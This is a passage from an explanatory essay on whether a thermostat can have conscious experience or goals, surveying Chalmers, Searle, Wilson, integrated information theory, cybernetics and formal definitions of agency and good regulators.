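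Chalmers wrote that a thermostat is not self-conscious, cannot think and is "not in the least intelligent". These abilities require a complex system to play the right causal roles, but he saw nothing that experience obviously requires and a thermostat lacks. He suspected that people find the idea of a conscious thermostat absurd partly because they imagine a tiny mind in the device, with thoughts about the weather. He meant only a "flash" of experience without concepts.

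Chalmers also answered the objection that we understand thermostats too well to believe they have experience. In his view, a full explanation of the brain would leave out experience too. People can build a thermostat without adding consciousness, but parents also make a child's brain without adding any. If these are reasons to deny that thermostats have experience, they are equally reasons to deny that people do.

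Chalmers does not seem to have become more committed to the theory since. Wilson, whose objection is discussed below, reports that Chalmers has more recently expressed a preference for idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental) over panpsychism. Closer to Truth's *Chalmers double aspect theory of information* calls the theory an early approach to the problem.

### Searle's review

Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, reviewed Chalmers's book for The New York Review of Books and treated the thermostat as proof that the book had gone badly wrong. Chalmers had asked anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy to explain why. Searle answered by applying his earlier claim about the causal powers of brains to consciousness. He argued that anything else that causes consciousness must have at least as much power to do so as the simplest conscious brain.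 He compared this to replacing his car's petrol engine with a diesel one, which can work differently but must produce as much power if the car is to go as fast. Searle wrote that the thermostat on his wall doesn't have enough structure to be even a remote candidate for consciousness.

A mechanic can measure an engine's power without knowing whether it is petrol or diesel. The argument needs a similar measure of the power to cause consciousness, but none exists, so nobody can measure a thermostat and find that it has too little. Chalmers replied along these lines in a letter, which the magazine printed with Searle's answer in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997). Chalmers agreed that a conscious system must have the power to produce consciousness, but considered this trivial. The question at issue was whether a thermostat has enough structure.

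Searle also pointed out that thermostats are not a single type of physical object. His own was a bimetallic strip, but others use expanding mercury, and a person who watches a thermometer and works the furnace by hand could also serve as one. He concluded that thermostats as a class have no common mechanism that could cause consciousness. This is a problem only for someone who thinks the material matters, and Chalmers held that two systems with the same detailed pattern of causes have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. But if every system with a thermostat's three states has a thermostat's experiences, he would have to accept the odd conclusion that the person, thermometer and furnace together have experiences in addition to the person's own.

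In his answer to the letter, Searle wrote that the only systems we know to be conscious have nervous systems, and that a blow to the head or a general anaesthetic can stop their consciousness by interfering with particular processes. A thermostat has nothing like these processes. Chalmers replied on his website that this shows only that we don't know thermostats to be conscious, which is a reason to be agnostic. He had never claimed more than that. He had described a thermostat's inner life to explore one version of his theory, in which all information has an experiential aspect, and had left open another version in which only some does.

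Searle's evidence is stronger than Chalmers allowed. If a patient under anaesthetic still has reflexes that respond differently to different stimuli, then discrimination and control can continue in a human body without any experience that the patient can later report. This suggests that experience requires more than discrimination and control, but doesn't prove it. The patient might have had experiences and forgotten them, or the reflexes might have experiences that don't belong to the patient. Chalmers relied on the second possibility elsewhere in the book.

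Searle's last objection was that information depends on an observer, as he had said in 1980 of a thermostat's beliefs. We can learn a tree's age from its rings only if we know how to read them, and a piece of metal is a thermostat only to someone who uses it as one. If we leave observers out, he wrote, everything contains information and the idea becomes empty. Chalmers answered that everything has mass too, but the idea of mass isn't empty, because different things have different amounts of it. Similarly, a theory of consciousness would depend on which information a system contains.

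Chalmers has a stronger argument than Searle about the strip, since it would go on opening and closing the contact in an empty house. But he concedes something to Searle in his account of rocks. He was willing to say, loosely, that a thermostat has experiences, but not that a rock does, because we pick out a thermostat as an information-processing system and a rock simply as an object. A rock would have experiences associated with its parts, but none would properly belong to the rock itself. On this account, the thermostat seems to be a single subject because of how people classify it.

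### Wilson on what experience is for

Chalmers doubted that being alive makes any difference in principle to whether something has experiences. The philosopher Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, thinks that being an animal does make a difference. She regards consciousness as an adaptation that helps animals that move and protect themselves deal with the problems of living. She attributes consciousness to worms and insects but not to thermostats or electrons, and allows that someone may one day build a conscious synthetic animal.

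Much of Wilson's evidence comes from people with disordered consciousness. After some strokes, patients ignore everything on one side, including half the food on their plate and approaching cars. Some patients with brain damage believe their own arm belongs to someone else and try to throw it out of bed. An animal normally knows through conscious experience what is part of it, what hurts and what needs protecting, and these patients show how dangerous it is to lose that. Wilson also argues that sensation would be pointless for a creature that couldn't move. Corals are animals, but they are fixed to the sea floor and can't escape harm, so she thinks they are unlikely to feel pain.

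A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits but does nothing to keep itself intact, and will carry on switching the heater even while being unscrewed from the wall. If experience exists because it helps animals look after themselves, there is no reason to expect it in a thermostat. Chalmers said he couldn't find a property that the mouse has, the thermostat lacks, and experience might require, but Wilson's theory provides one in self-maintenance.

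Her answer holds only if natural selection produced experience and did not merely shape it. She raises this difficulty herself with the example of weight. Weight is useful to animals because it keeps them on the ground, but evolution did not create it, since everything with mass has weight. Evolution only gave each species a suitable amount. Chalmers could say the same about experience: it already existed, and evolution organised it into something useful in animals. The stroke patients are evidence that organised experience is useful, which both sides accept.

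Chalmers would also object, because he holds that we can always explain behaviour physically without mentioning experience. If so, the advantage of noticing a car on the left could come entirely from the brain's processing, and natural selection would favour that processing whether or not it felt like anything. Wilson's argument works only if experience itself affects what animals do. Most people believe it does, but the clinical cases can't show this, because the patients have lost both the experience and the processing that goes with it.

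Wilson also argues more directly that if her behaviour were only as flexible as the average thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. We judge corpses the same way. The inference is sensible but not certain, since some completely paralysed people are fully conscious. Wilson mentions such patients and treats them as exceptions caused by illness. We know they are conscious because they have human brains and sometimes recover and tell us, and neither is true of a thermostat.

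### Which parts of the thermostat count

If information has an experiential aspect, we need to know which information a thermostat contains. Chalmers counted three states in it, but the number depends on which chain of causes we follow. The heater-only thermostat from the earlier example illustrates this.

| Cause | Effect | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the strip | What happens to the contact: it closes, opens or stays as it is | three |
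| Position of the contact | Whether the heater is on or off | two |
| Temperature of the strip while the heater is on | How soon the heater will go off | a continuous range |

Each of these differences affects something, so each counts as information by Chalmers' definition. If all information has an experiential aspect, a single thermostat has at least three sets of experiences. Chalmers saw that tracing causes in slightly different ways would pick out a great many subjects, including many near-copies of himself inside his own head, which he found harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

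A related worry is that most of what happens in a human brain seems to be unconscious. A simple feedback loop, much like a thermostat, narrows the pupil in bright light, and nobody feels it happen. Chalmers answered that the information in such processes may have experiences that belong to another subject. This answer is consistent, but it rules out the only direct check on the theory. Each of us can observe only our own experiences, and the absence of the loop's experiences among them would no longer be evidence against the theory.

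Chalmers considered several ways to restrict the theory. One was to require that information be amplified, so that a small difference has a large effect. A thermostat would meet this requirement, since a slight movement of metal turns a furnace on and off. He also suggested that more amplification might mean more intense experience, in which case the same thermostat might experience more intensely when connected to a bigger boiler.

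Chalmers also considered a possible restriction that only active causes count. On the morning described earlier, the contact closes at 06:00 and stays closed until 06:40. If experience requires change, the thermostat might have a flash of experience each time the contact switches and none in between. If a steady state is enough, it would have one unvarying experience for forty minutes. Chalmers had an intuition that some activity is needed, but said he didn't know.

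### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a rule for deciding which parts count. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole contains information that its parts do not contain separately, a quantity called Φ (phi). Tononi's standard example of a minimal system is a photodiode, whose sensor turns on a detector when light falls on it.

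A thermostat without a dead band has the same form. Suppose that its strip is either warm or cold, that the contact takes its state from the strip a moment later, and that the strip's temperature depends only on the room. In the version of the theory that Tononi published in 2008, we ask how much the present state of the whole reveals about its state a moment ago. The strip and the contact could have been in any of four combinations. If the contact is closed now, the strip must have been cold, which leaves two. We then subtract what each part reveals about its own past when we treat it as cut off from the other. The contact takes its state from the strip and the strip from the room, so neither reveals anything about its own past, and

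$$\Phi = \log_2\frac{4}{2} - (0 + 0) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

By this measure, the thermostat has a little consciousness. A person in a warm room has far more, because her state rules out an enormous number of others she could have been in, including every one with different sights, sounds or thoughts.

A revised version of the theory, from 2014, assigns the same device a Φ of zero because it requires the parts to affect one another in both directions. In this simplified thermostat, the strip moves the contact, but the contact doesn't affect the strip. A photodiode has a Φ above zero only if its detector belongs to an internal loop. The answer for a real thermostat is less clear. In models where a magnet beside the contact provides the dead band, the magnet also pulls on the strip. If we include the heater and the room, the system forms a loop by design, since the heater warms the room and the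 room warms the strip.

When systems overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ. In a reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore denied that the United States has a consciousness in addition to those of its people. They said that, like Searle, they object to certain kinds of panpsychism. The rule avoids Chalmers' crowd of near-copies, but it might ascribe the experience to the heated house rather than the thermostat, if the loop through the room had a higher Φ than the thermostat alone.

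In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that dreaming, being awake and being aware of oneself differ in kind, and that it is absurd to treat them as different amounts of one quantity. He traces the mistake to Shannon's measure, which counts information in bits and so leaves out the structure that information has in the sense of knowledge. This is a stronger objection to Φ than to Chalmers, whose information spaces include the relations between states as well as their number.

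### Small networks that satisfy large theories

Other theories besides Tononi's also seem to count very small systems as conscious. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) took several leading theories that each link consciousness to some kind of brain process and looked for the smallest network that would have that process.

| What the theory links to consciousness | A small network that has it |
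|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals travel back as well as forward | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three connected neurons |
| A competition between neurons, which feedback to their inputs keeps stable | Seven neurons |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat, as a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron |
| A loosely connected cluster with many internal states | Nine neurons |

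If any of these processes were sufficient for consciousness, the network beside it would be conscious. Herzog and colleagues thought nobody would want to accept this, and concluded that the theories are incomplete. The processes may well be necessary for consciousness, but something else must also be needed.

They then considered what a theorist might add to make a simple system conscious. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who explain perception as a loop between sensing and acting, say that consciousness arises only with attention and planning, as when a driver on a familiar road starts looking for a turning. But a few extra neurons can supply a simple form of attention. Adding cognition doesn't help either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without feeling anything. Requiring a minimum number of neurons also fails, because ten billion neurons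 in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

Complexity looks like a better requirement, and Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had proposed a way of measuring it in 1998. The nine-neuron network shows how cheaply a system can score well. It consists of three groups of three, with very weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state is a string of $p$ bits. The neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. However long the string is, they finish within a fifth of a second, because

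$$100 + 50 + 25 + \dots + \frac{200}{2^p} = 200\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) < 200$$

Increasing $p$ can give the group any number of internal states without adding a neuron. This is an objection to the formal measure, since no real neuron could halve its time indefinitely. But a theory that defines consciousness by a formal measure has to count any system that scores well on it as conscious.

Victor Lamme, who proposed the theory of recurrent processing, has allowed that each small network may have some almost vanishing consciousness, and integrated information theory implies much the same about any small system with a Φ above zero. Herzog and colleagues object that this view makes it hard to explain why a person has a single consciousness. If two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own experience, were connected, there might be one experience, still two, or several new ones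 for the new combinations of neurons. The same question would arise if two thermostats were wired together. Integrated information theory's rule about the highest Φ is one attempt to answer it.

John Taylor, whose theory of working memory was among those criticised, found the argument interesting and its result disturbing. Herzog and colleagues thought that similar considerations also apply to Searle's view that consciousness depends on biological tissue, presumably because a few living neurons are biological tissue too. Searle could answer that he had always required the right processes in the tissue, but he couldn't say what they were.

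Like Wilson's comparison with corpses, the argument relies on a judgement about which things are obviously not conscious. Chalmers had considered the same sort of tiny system and reached a different conclusion. He thought no theory of processing could explain experience, while Herzog and colleagues believe that science can explain it and that theorists haven't found the missing conditions. They proposed the small networks as a test that any future theory should pass.

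Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, later drew up a checklist for theories of consciousness and assessed 13 of them against it. One criterion is that a theory must explain why the same kind of processing is sometimes conscious and sometimes not. For example, if an experimenter shows someone an arrow very briefly and then covers it with another shape, the person may not see the arrow, although it still affects how fast she responds. A theory should explain what changes when she does see it. Six model neurons can reproduce the way perception switches when each eye sees a different picture, but Doerig and colleagues regard that as a model of the switching, not of consciousness.

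Experiments of this kind depend on people who can say what they saw. A thermostat can't say anything, and nobody knows of a state in which it has experience that could be compared with a state in which it has none. The experiments could still bear on thermostats indirectly, by supporting a theory that applies to them. But the results come from human brains, and a theorist must decide which features of those brains matter for experience before applying the results to a metal strip.

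## Whether correcting an error amounts to having a goal

Unlike experience, a goal seems to be something an observer could detect by watching what a thermostat does. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to explain how. They wanted scientists to be able to talk about purpose without supposing that a future event can cause a present one.

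According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried during the war to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

### Purpose and negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its inner workings. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation with something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological, in their terms, if negative feedback controls it.

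In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not treat every machine as having a purpose. A torpedo that steers towards its target has one. A clock's makers had a purpose in building it, but the clock itself has none, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position. Someone can use a gun for a purpose but can just as easily fire it at random.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that it is vague to define purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but they thought our own voluntary actions undeniably have a purpose. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to her mouth and doesn't choose which muscles to contract. In patients with a damaged cerebellum, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings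 in the same way, so they suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in such movements.

Their paper doesn't mention thermostats, but a thermostat clearly uses negative feedback and belongs among the systems they called non-predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The thermostat is like the amoeba because it leaves the heater on until the room has passed 21 °C.

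Other parts of the definition fit a thermostat less well. It never reaches a final condition, because the temperature keeps rising and falling all winter. The heat also comes from the furnace, not the thermostat. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as passive if a thing only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does. By that standard, a thermostat alone is passive, so it can't be purposeful, although a thermostat and furnace together can be.

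In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every step of the argument. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that "correlation" ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. And he found it hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

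A hot cup of coffee approaches room temperature, and it cools faster the further it is from that temperature, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Rosenblueth and colleagues couldn't exclude the coffee as passive, because the heat it gives off was stored in the coffee itself. To exclude it, they would have to deny that its cooling "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they don't specify in their definition when such an interpretation is justified.

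In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor's objections to their paper by imagining a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. It might make no difference to a prediction of the car's path, but a human driver wants the man dead and believes that the car will kill him, and Taylor thought that purpose consists in such wants and beliefs. He used "belief" loosely enough that if a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

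On Taylor's account, a thermostat has a goal only if it also has a belief about what will achieve that goal. McCarthy ascribed a goal to the thermostat but no belief about what the furnace does, so his thermostat would not have a purpose in Taylor's sense.

### Comparing a rule with a goal

If an observer can call almost any outcome a goal, we need to know when it is worth doing so. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) suggests a way to calculate this, based on Dennett's intentional stance. It compares two kinds of description of a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that gives the system's outputs from its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and an environment, and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves the goal.

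They associate device descriptions with Dennett's physical stance and leave out his design stance. But a rule linking inputs to outputs doesn't mention what a system is made of, so it seems closer to the design stance.

Let $x$ be the inputs so far and $y$ the outputs. Each device description $d$ gives the outputs some probability, and $M_d$ is the average of these probabilities, with a weight $w_d$ for each description. $M_g$ is a similar average over possible goals $u$, where $\pi_u$ is the policy of a system that pursues $u$ but sometimes makes mistakes:

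$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

If the observer starts by thinking that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predicted each move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The agent descriptions predicted each move on the assumption that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability each kind of description assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better prediction.

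| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of $k$ between the scores corresponds to odds of $e^k$ to 1. The odds are therefore more than 900 to 1 that the triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent, and nearly 300 million to 1 that the circling triangle is a device.

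These odds depend on which descriptions are compared. The agent score for the triangle that changes its mind comes from descriptions that allow a change of goal. Without them the score is 92.1, and the device description wins. The four balloons were also the only goals considered, so a triangle trying to avoid walls would probably have been classified as a device.

Orseau and colleagues discussed the thermostat as a borderline case, though they did not calculate scores for it. Describing it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is too low is about as simple as describing it as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. They considered the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo easier to describe as an agent, because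 it plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

The balance for the thermostat is delicate. Suppose that one device description and one agent description both predict every switch of the heater. Only their starting weights then matter. In the version of the theory that covers every computable device, a description of length $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. If we weight goals in the same way and the agent description is three bits longer, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is

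$$\frac{2^{-3}}{1 + 2^{-3}} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If the agent description is three bits shorter than the device description, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 8/9. Watching the thermostat for longer would not change either figure, but writing the descriptions in a different programming language easily could. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and this dependence matters most for systems as simple as a thermostat.

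The dead band slightly favours the device description. The switching rule explains why the heater is sometimes on and sometimes off at 20 °C, but the goal of staying close to 20 °C explains this only if we add a second goal of switching as seldom as possible.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach in *Discovering Agents*. One is that it can't work in very simple settings, because no description of the behaviour can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The thermostat, for example, distinguishes three ranges of temperature and two previous states of the heater, which makes six situations. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any rule for turning the heater on or off in them, and it is hard to state a goal more briefly than that.

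The other objection is that the comparison uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does the best possible thing for stopping the water, so an observer might classify it as an agent, even though the rock would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

### Reversing the heater

Kenton and colleagues base their own definition on this kind of change. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse standing on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

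$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of only 0.25. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left. It first needs a chance to discover the change, for example by trying many times. If it then changes its choice, this is evidence that it was choosing right in order to get the cheese.

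Kenton and colleagues test whether a thermostat is an agent by imagining that its heater is altered to cool the room. At 17 °C, the thermostat still closes its contact, which turns the heater on. The room gets colder, so the contact stays closed and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change in what the heater does, so by their definition it isn't an agent. Opening a window wouldn't test this, because it lowers the room's temperature without changing what the heater does, and the thermostat responds using the same rule as before.

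The reversed heater also reveals a weakness in the 1943 definition. The feedback is no longer negative, since the response to an error now makes the error bigger. If negative feedback gives a thermostat its purpose, the thermostat has lost its purpose even though nobody has touched it. The purpose would have to belong to the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room.

A person who didn't know the heater was reversed would also make the room colder at first. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually change what they do once someone told them about the reversal. A plain thermostat can't learn about it, either from someone else or on its own.

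They add that the answer changes if we include the process that created the thermostat. If its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have reversed the switch, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The frozen policy it produces generally isn't, because it no longer changes when the effects of its actions change.

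Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But including the designers lets almost any useful object pass. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, she would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together are an agent too. We already knew that plumbers and engineers have goals, but the result also explains why a thermostat looks goal-directed. Dretske's explanation is similar, in that the engineer's reasons account for the wiring.

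A small addition would let a thermostat adapt to a heater whose controls had been reversed, without help from its designers. It could check whether the room has warmed after ten minutes of heating and, if the room has cooled instead, swap its on and off commands. But it would cope with hardly any other change, such as a heater that works only when someone opens a valve. Adapting to one change is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to pursue a goal.

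It isn't clear whether this controller changes its policy. We could say that it had one rule before the heater was reversed and another afterwards, or that it followed a single, longer rule throughout, which covered the case where heating made the room colder. The same question applies to a frozen policy trained in many houses, some with reversed heaters.

### Whether the answer depends on a frame

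Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a reference frame, by which they mean a set of commitments that the system itself doesn't settle. They define an agent as an individual, separate from its surroundings, that is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on the frame.

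An observer has to draw a boundary to decide what counts as the individual. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or part of the world. For a thermostat, the boundary could enclose the metal strip, the whole device, or the device and the furnace. Under the 1943 definition of active behaviour, this choice can determine whether the thermostat counts as having a purpose.

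The source of an action is often obvious. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. For less obvious cases, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method for finding agents depends on which variables are in the causal model. A model of the thermostat that includes the designers' decisions contains something that adapts to a reversed heater, but a model of only the strip, the contact and the room doesn't.

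Goals present a different difficulty, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face an extreme version of this problem, because if every outcome is worth zero, any behaviour is as good as any other. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or, like Dennett, useful ones.

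Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. It adapts every time it turns the heater on or off if any change of output counts, but never if the rule itself has to change. Under the stricter definition, the controller that can cope with a reversed heater adapts if we think of it as switching between two rules, but not if we think of it as following one.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't support a claim that strong. Someone who wants to know whether a thermostat will keep a house warm after an electrician reverses the heater has a good reason to care about changes in the rule. Once she has drawn the boundary and decided which changes count, the answer doesn't depend on her. A plain thermostat will let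 the house get cold after the reversal.

The argument also doesn't show that every reasonable frame leaves us equally unsure about every system. A person would adapt to a reversed heater, a blocked chimney or a fuel shortage, and she would count as adaptive under most reasonable standards, while the thermostat meets only the loosest. Comparing the two across many frames could therefore distinguish them even if no single frame is correct.

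### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that an observer can easily find a goal in a system. They describe the system only by its policy. The observer then looks for a "teleo-environment", an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. If no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding there at least once, the observer may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed.

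A goal that requires only one success can fit a thermostat, although it seems wrong for a device that has to keep a room warm all winter. Suppose an inspector will call once, at an unknown time, and success means having the room between 18 and 22 °C when she arrives. Suppose also that the room starts in that range and warms and cools at the same rates as on the morning described earlier. The thermostat keeps the room in range the whole time, so it is certain to succeed and no policy could do better. An observer may therefore ascribe this goal to it, along with the belief that heating warms the room.

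A thermostat with a narrower dead band would be just as certain to pass the inspection, so the goal doesn't explain why this one switches at 19 and 21 °C. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic system, there is another teleo-environment that does explain its exact behaviour. In this environment, if the system departs from what it actually does, it can never succeed afterwards. The thermostat would then turn on the heater below 19 °C because it believes that success would otherwise be impossible. The same method gives beliefs and a goal to a timer or a jammed thermostat. McGregor and colleagues also find that a partly random system always has some interpretation, though perhaps a trivial one. For example, if success is certain whatever happens, any behaviour is as good as any other.

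We therefore can't identify agents just by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. McGregor and colleagues think this is a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. It doesn't defeat that approach, because Orseau and colleagues can weight each goal by its simplicity. To state exactly the goal of following the switching rule, we have to state the rule, so the goal can't be a simpler explanation than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues agree that such explanations will rarely be useful, and say that their theory doesn't yet show which interpretations are better than others.

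Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, impose a stricter condition. An observer must match each of a system's internal states with a set of probabilities about something hidden. When an input changes the system's state, the new probabilities must be the ones that Bayes' theorem requires. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those beliefs, in a decision problem that specifies how the hidden thing changes, what the system observes and what earns a reward. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Biehl and Virgo propose that a system and such an interpretation together make up an agent.

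The thermostat has an interpretation that meets this condition. Let the hidden state be whether the room needs heat, and suppose the need begins only when a reading is below 19 °C and ends only when one is above 21 °C. Under this interpretation, the thermostat is certain that the room needs heat when the contact is closed, and certain that it doesn't when the contact is open. A reading inside the dead band changes neither the need nor the belief. If the thermostat receives a reward whenever the heater matches the need, it receives one every time, so its actions are the best possible.

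This interpretation still works when the heater is reversed. Biehl and Virgo require the system's beliefs to be consistent with one another and with its actions, but allow them to be wrong about the real environment. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't consider how the system was created. A thermostat that is freezing a house can therefore still count as a rational agent with wrong beliefs about the house. A light switch can also count as a rational agent, if we take the hidden state to be whether somebody wants the light on.

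### Whether a regulator needs a model

These interpretations come from an observer, who may or may not find them useful. A much-cited theorem seems to offer something more definite, since it has been taken to imply that any successful regulator contains a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, measured success by how little the outcomes vary. If outcome $z$ has probability $p(z)$, the measure is the entropy

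$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," by Conant and Ashby, defines an optimal regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of outcomes. It proves that for the simplest optimal regulators, each state of the controlled system determines what the regulator does.

For the proof, suppose that a regulator responds to the same state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. By using one response more often, it could make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal and so reduce the entropy. Changing them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, for example, would reduce it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The regulator therefore can't have been optimal, so in an optimal regulator all the responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep only one response for each state without changing the outcomes, which leaves a mapping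 from states to responses.

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", overstates its result. They noted that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. By "model" they meant little more than a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. A thermostat without a dead band has such a mapping, from cold to on and from warm to off. A thermostat with a dead band can be on or off at the same temperature, so it has one only if the system's state includes whether the heater was already on. Even a regulator that always does the same thing has a mapping, since every state leads to the same response.

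Conant and Ashby's measure of success also leaves out the set point. A room that is always at 5 °C has an entropy of zero, however uncomfortable it is. They called regulation that waits for an error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before it can work. The thermostat uses this method. A cow can use it too, by producing more heat after its blood has cooled, but the nerves in its skin usually detect cold air before that happens. Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulation that acts before an error occurs, although they held that the theorem applies to both kinds.

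Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem that covers every successful regulator. An observer first chooses a good set $G$, containing the combinations of regulator state $x$ and environment state $y$ that count as success. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the two together never leave once they are in it. The observer can then treat the regulator in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ allows:

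$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

By the theorem, a regulator is good in this sense exactly when three conditions hold: these beliefs change consistently as it acts and receives inputs, they always imply that its goal is satisfied, and at least one of its states has a belief that could be true. The regulator may forget what it has learned, but not rule out a possibility without a reason.

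For the thermostat, let the good set be every combination in which the room is between 18 and 22 °C. Suppose the thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes, and between readings the room warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 0.5 °C if it is off. One possible choice of $R$ gives the following beliefs.

| Heater | What the thermostat believes | After ten more minutes |
|---|---|---|
| On | The room is between 18.5 and 21 °C | 19.5 to 22 °C; the heater goes off if the reading is above 21 °C |
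| Off | The room is between 19 and 22 °C | 18.5 to 21.5 °C; the heater comes on if the reading is below 19 °C |

The room always ends up within the range for the heater's new state, so the beliefs remain true, but they are vague. If the heater is on and the next reading is 20 °C, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20 °C. The thermostat stores only one bit, so it goes back to believing that the room is between 18.5 and 21 °C.

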